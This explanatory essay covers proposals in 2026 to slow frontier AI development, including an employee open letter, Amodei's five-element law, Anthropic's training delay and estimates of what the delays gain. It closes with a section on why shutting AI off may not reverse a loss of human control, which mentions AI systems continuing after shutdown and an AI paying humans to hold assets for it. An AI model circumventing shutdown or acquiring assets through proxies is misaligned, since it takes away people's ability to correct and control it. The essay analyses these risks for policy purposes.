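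Training the most capable AI looks most like building battleships. Few organisations can afford it, they need huge data centres that are hard to hide, and each is afraid of falling behind. An agreement to limit training could therefore work for a time if the parties can inspect each other. Limiting the use of AI would be harder, because millions of people use it in private and benefit immediately. None of the five cases involved a technology so useful to so many people and so easy to use unseen. Mowshowitz similarly argues that anyone who doubts that countries can agree to slow AI development should expect limiting what people then do with it to be far harder.

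### What people asked for, promised and required in 2026

In 2026 many people in the AI industry began calling for restraint. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,134 signatures by the end of its first day, 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number later rose to 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that growth, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

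The letter's signers already see a danger, but they write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is evidence that a lack of warning is not the main obstacle. It counts against Greenblatt's expectation that people who know where they are heading will change course out of self-interest, although the letter is about fast, uncontrolled progress, not a slow loss of influence.

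Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had gone further by the end of November. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower growth in capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined a law with five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
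2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before anyone used it to improve its successors.
5. The government could block models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

OpenAI also called for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei still considers a full pause impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

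Others want much more. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Eli Lifland of the same group supports Amodei's first three elements but thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so taking that long would require an international agreement. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate one. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

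Anthropic has also made some promises that do not depend on a new law. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also said it could get longer if progress was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic will also try out a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones.

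Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company had new shareholders to please and still chose to wait while its rivals did not, which is modest evidence against the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

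Six weeks may matter a good deal to Anthropic and still hardly slow AI down. Lifland reports median estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
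| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

By this estimate, each week of the training delay gains less than half a day. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its researchers can use what they learn in the model they start training in January. A waiting period gains more time because it applies to every new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. These figures are very uncertain, and they assume that companies keep to the waiting periods throughout that process. Lifland thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low.

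Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI companies to stop, is scathing about the 14 days. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the 50 to 85. If six more generations of Claude separated today's models from a dangerous one, 14 days for each would add up to twelve weeks.

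The delays could matter more as an example to other companies. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because employees and customers prefer companies that follow them. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. This is the kind of restraining feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also speeds up the AI race by trying to lead it, and that even its own standards are far too low.

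Companies can drop such promises, so legal requirements matter. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. These laws help outsiders notice a problem, but neither limits how fast capabilities may grow. Bills to regulate the most advanced AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and neither wants companies to escape liability merely by complying with it.

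The slow pace of politics is a problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. A waiting period of two or three months would help only if legislators used the time.

Even if Congress adopted all five of Amodei's elements, people could still hand over their decisions to existing AI. The proposals cover how companies build and release new models, while gradual disempowerment comes mainly from how everyone else uses AI. Slower development would give schools, courts and firms more time to adapt, but they would still have to work out which decisions to keep.

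### Why an off switch may not be enough

Even if people notice the loss and agree to act, and every AI system obeys an order to shut down, they may still be unable to reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* identifies three assumptions behind the idea that people can just switch AI off: they can spot the danger in time, they can find the machines responsible, and stopping those machines will not do more harm than leaving them on.

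The second assumption can fail when many systems work together. If one AI orders supplies, another schedules the lorries and a third pays the bills, the other two may keep acting on the first one's last orders after it is switched off. Switching it off also does not undo what people and machines have already done with its output.

The third assumption fails when people depend on the system. Suppose officials suspect that the AI in charge of a port will cause $400 million of damage unless they stop it. If stopping it would close the port and cost $200 million, then on cost alone they should act only if they are more than 50% sure. If the port can switch to an older system for $20 million, they need to be only more than 5% sure. People who depend heavily on AI therefore need much stronger evidence to justify intervening, and by the time they have it, the damage may be done.

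A backup lowers that threshold only if it is independent. More copies of the same AI would keep the port open when one machine broke down, but they would share the same faults, and officials would have more machines to stop. The port would need a different system, staff who still know how to use it, and regular practice at switching over. It would also need a clear rule about who can give the order. Officials could set some limits in advance, so that the AI stops automatically at a warning sign and they can investigate afterwards.

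All this costs money every year and looks wasteful until something goes wrong. Firms under competitive pressure will be tempted to spend less on it, so regulators would probably have to require it for essential services, as they require hospitals to have emergency generators.

Backups help people stop relying on particular systems, but people also need to avoid steps that would make the loss irreversible for everyone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI systems' right to own assets, since people might find it very hard to recover wealth that those systems legally owned. Mowshowitz doubts that such a rule would hold, because an AI could pay a human to own things on its behalf. A legislature could also make any authority it gives to AI expire after a few years unless legislators vote to renew it. That authority would then lapse by default, whereas people would have to organise to take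 back authority transferred indefinitely.

It is hard to know when a loss has become irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly points out that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. People might also lose any realistic chance of recovery long before they suffer the consequences. Mowshowitz compares this to a poker player who is still in the hand but will lose whatever cards come, and quotes a researcher who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5 years away. Those figures are guesses. A country could at least test whether it can still switch its essential systems to their backups by doing so for a day each year.
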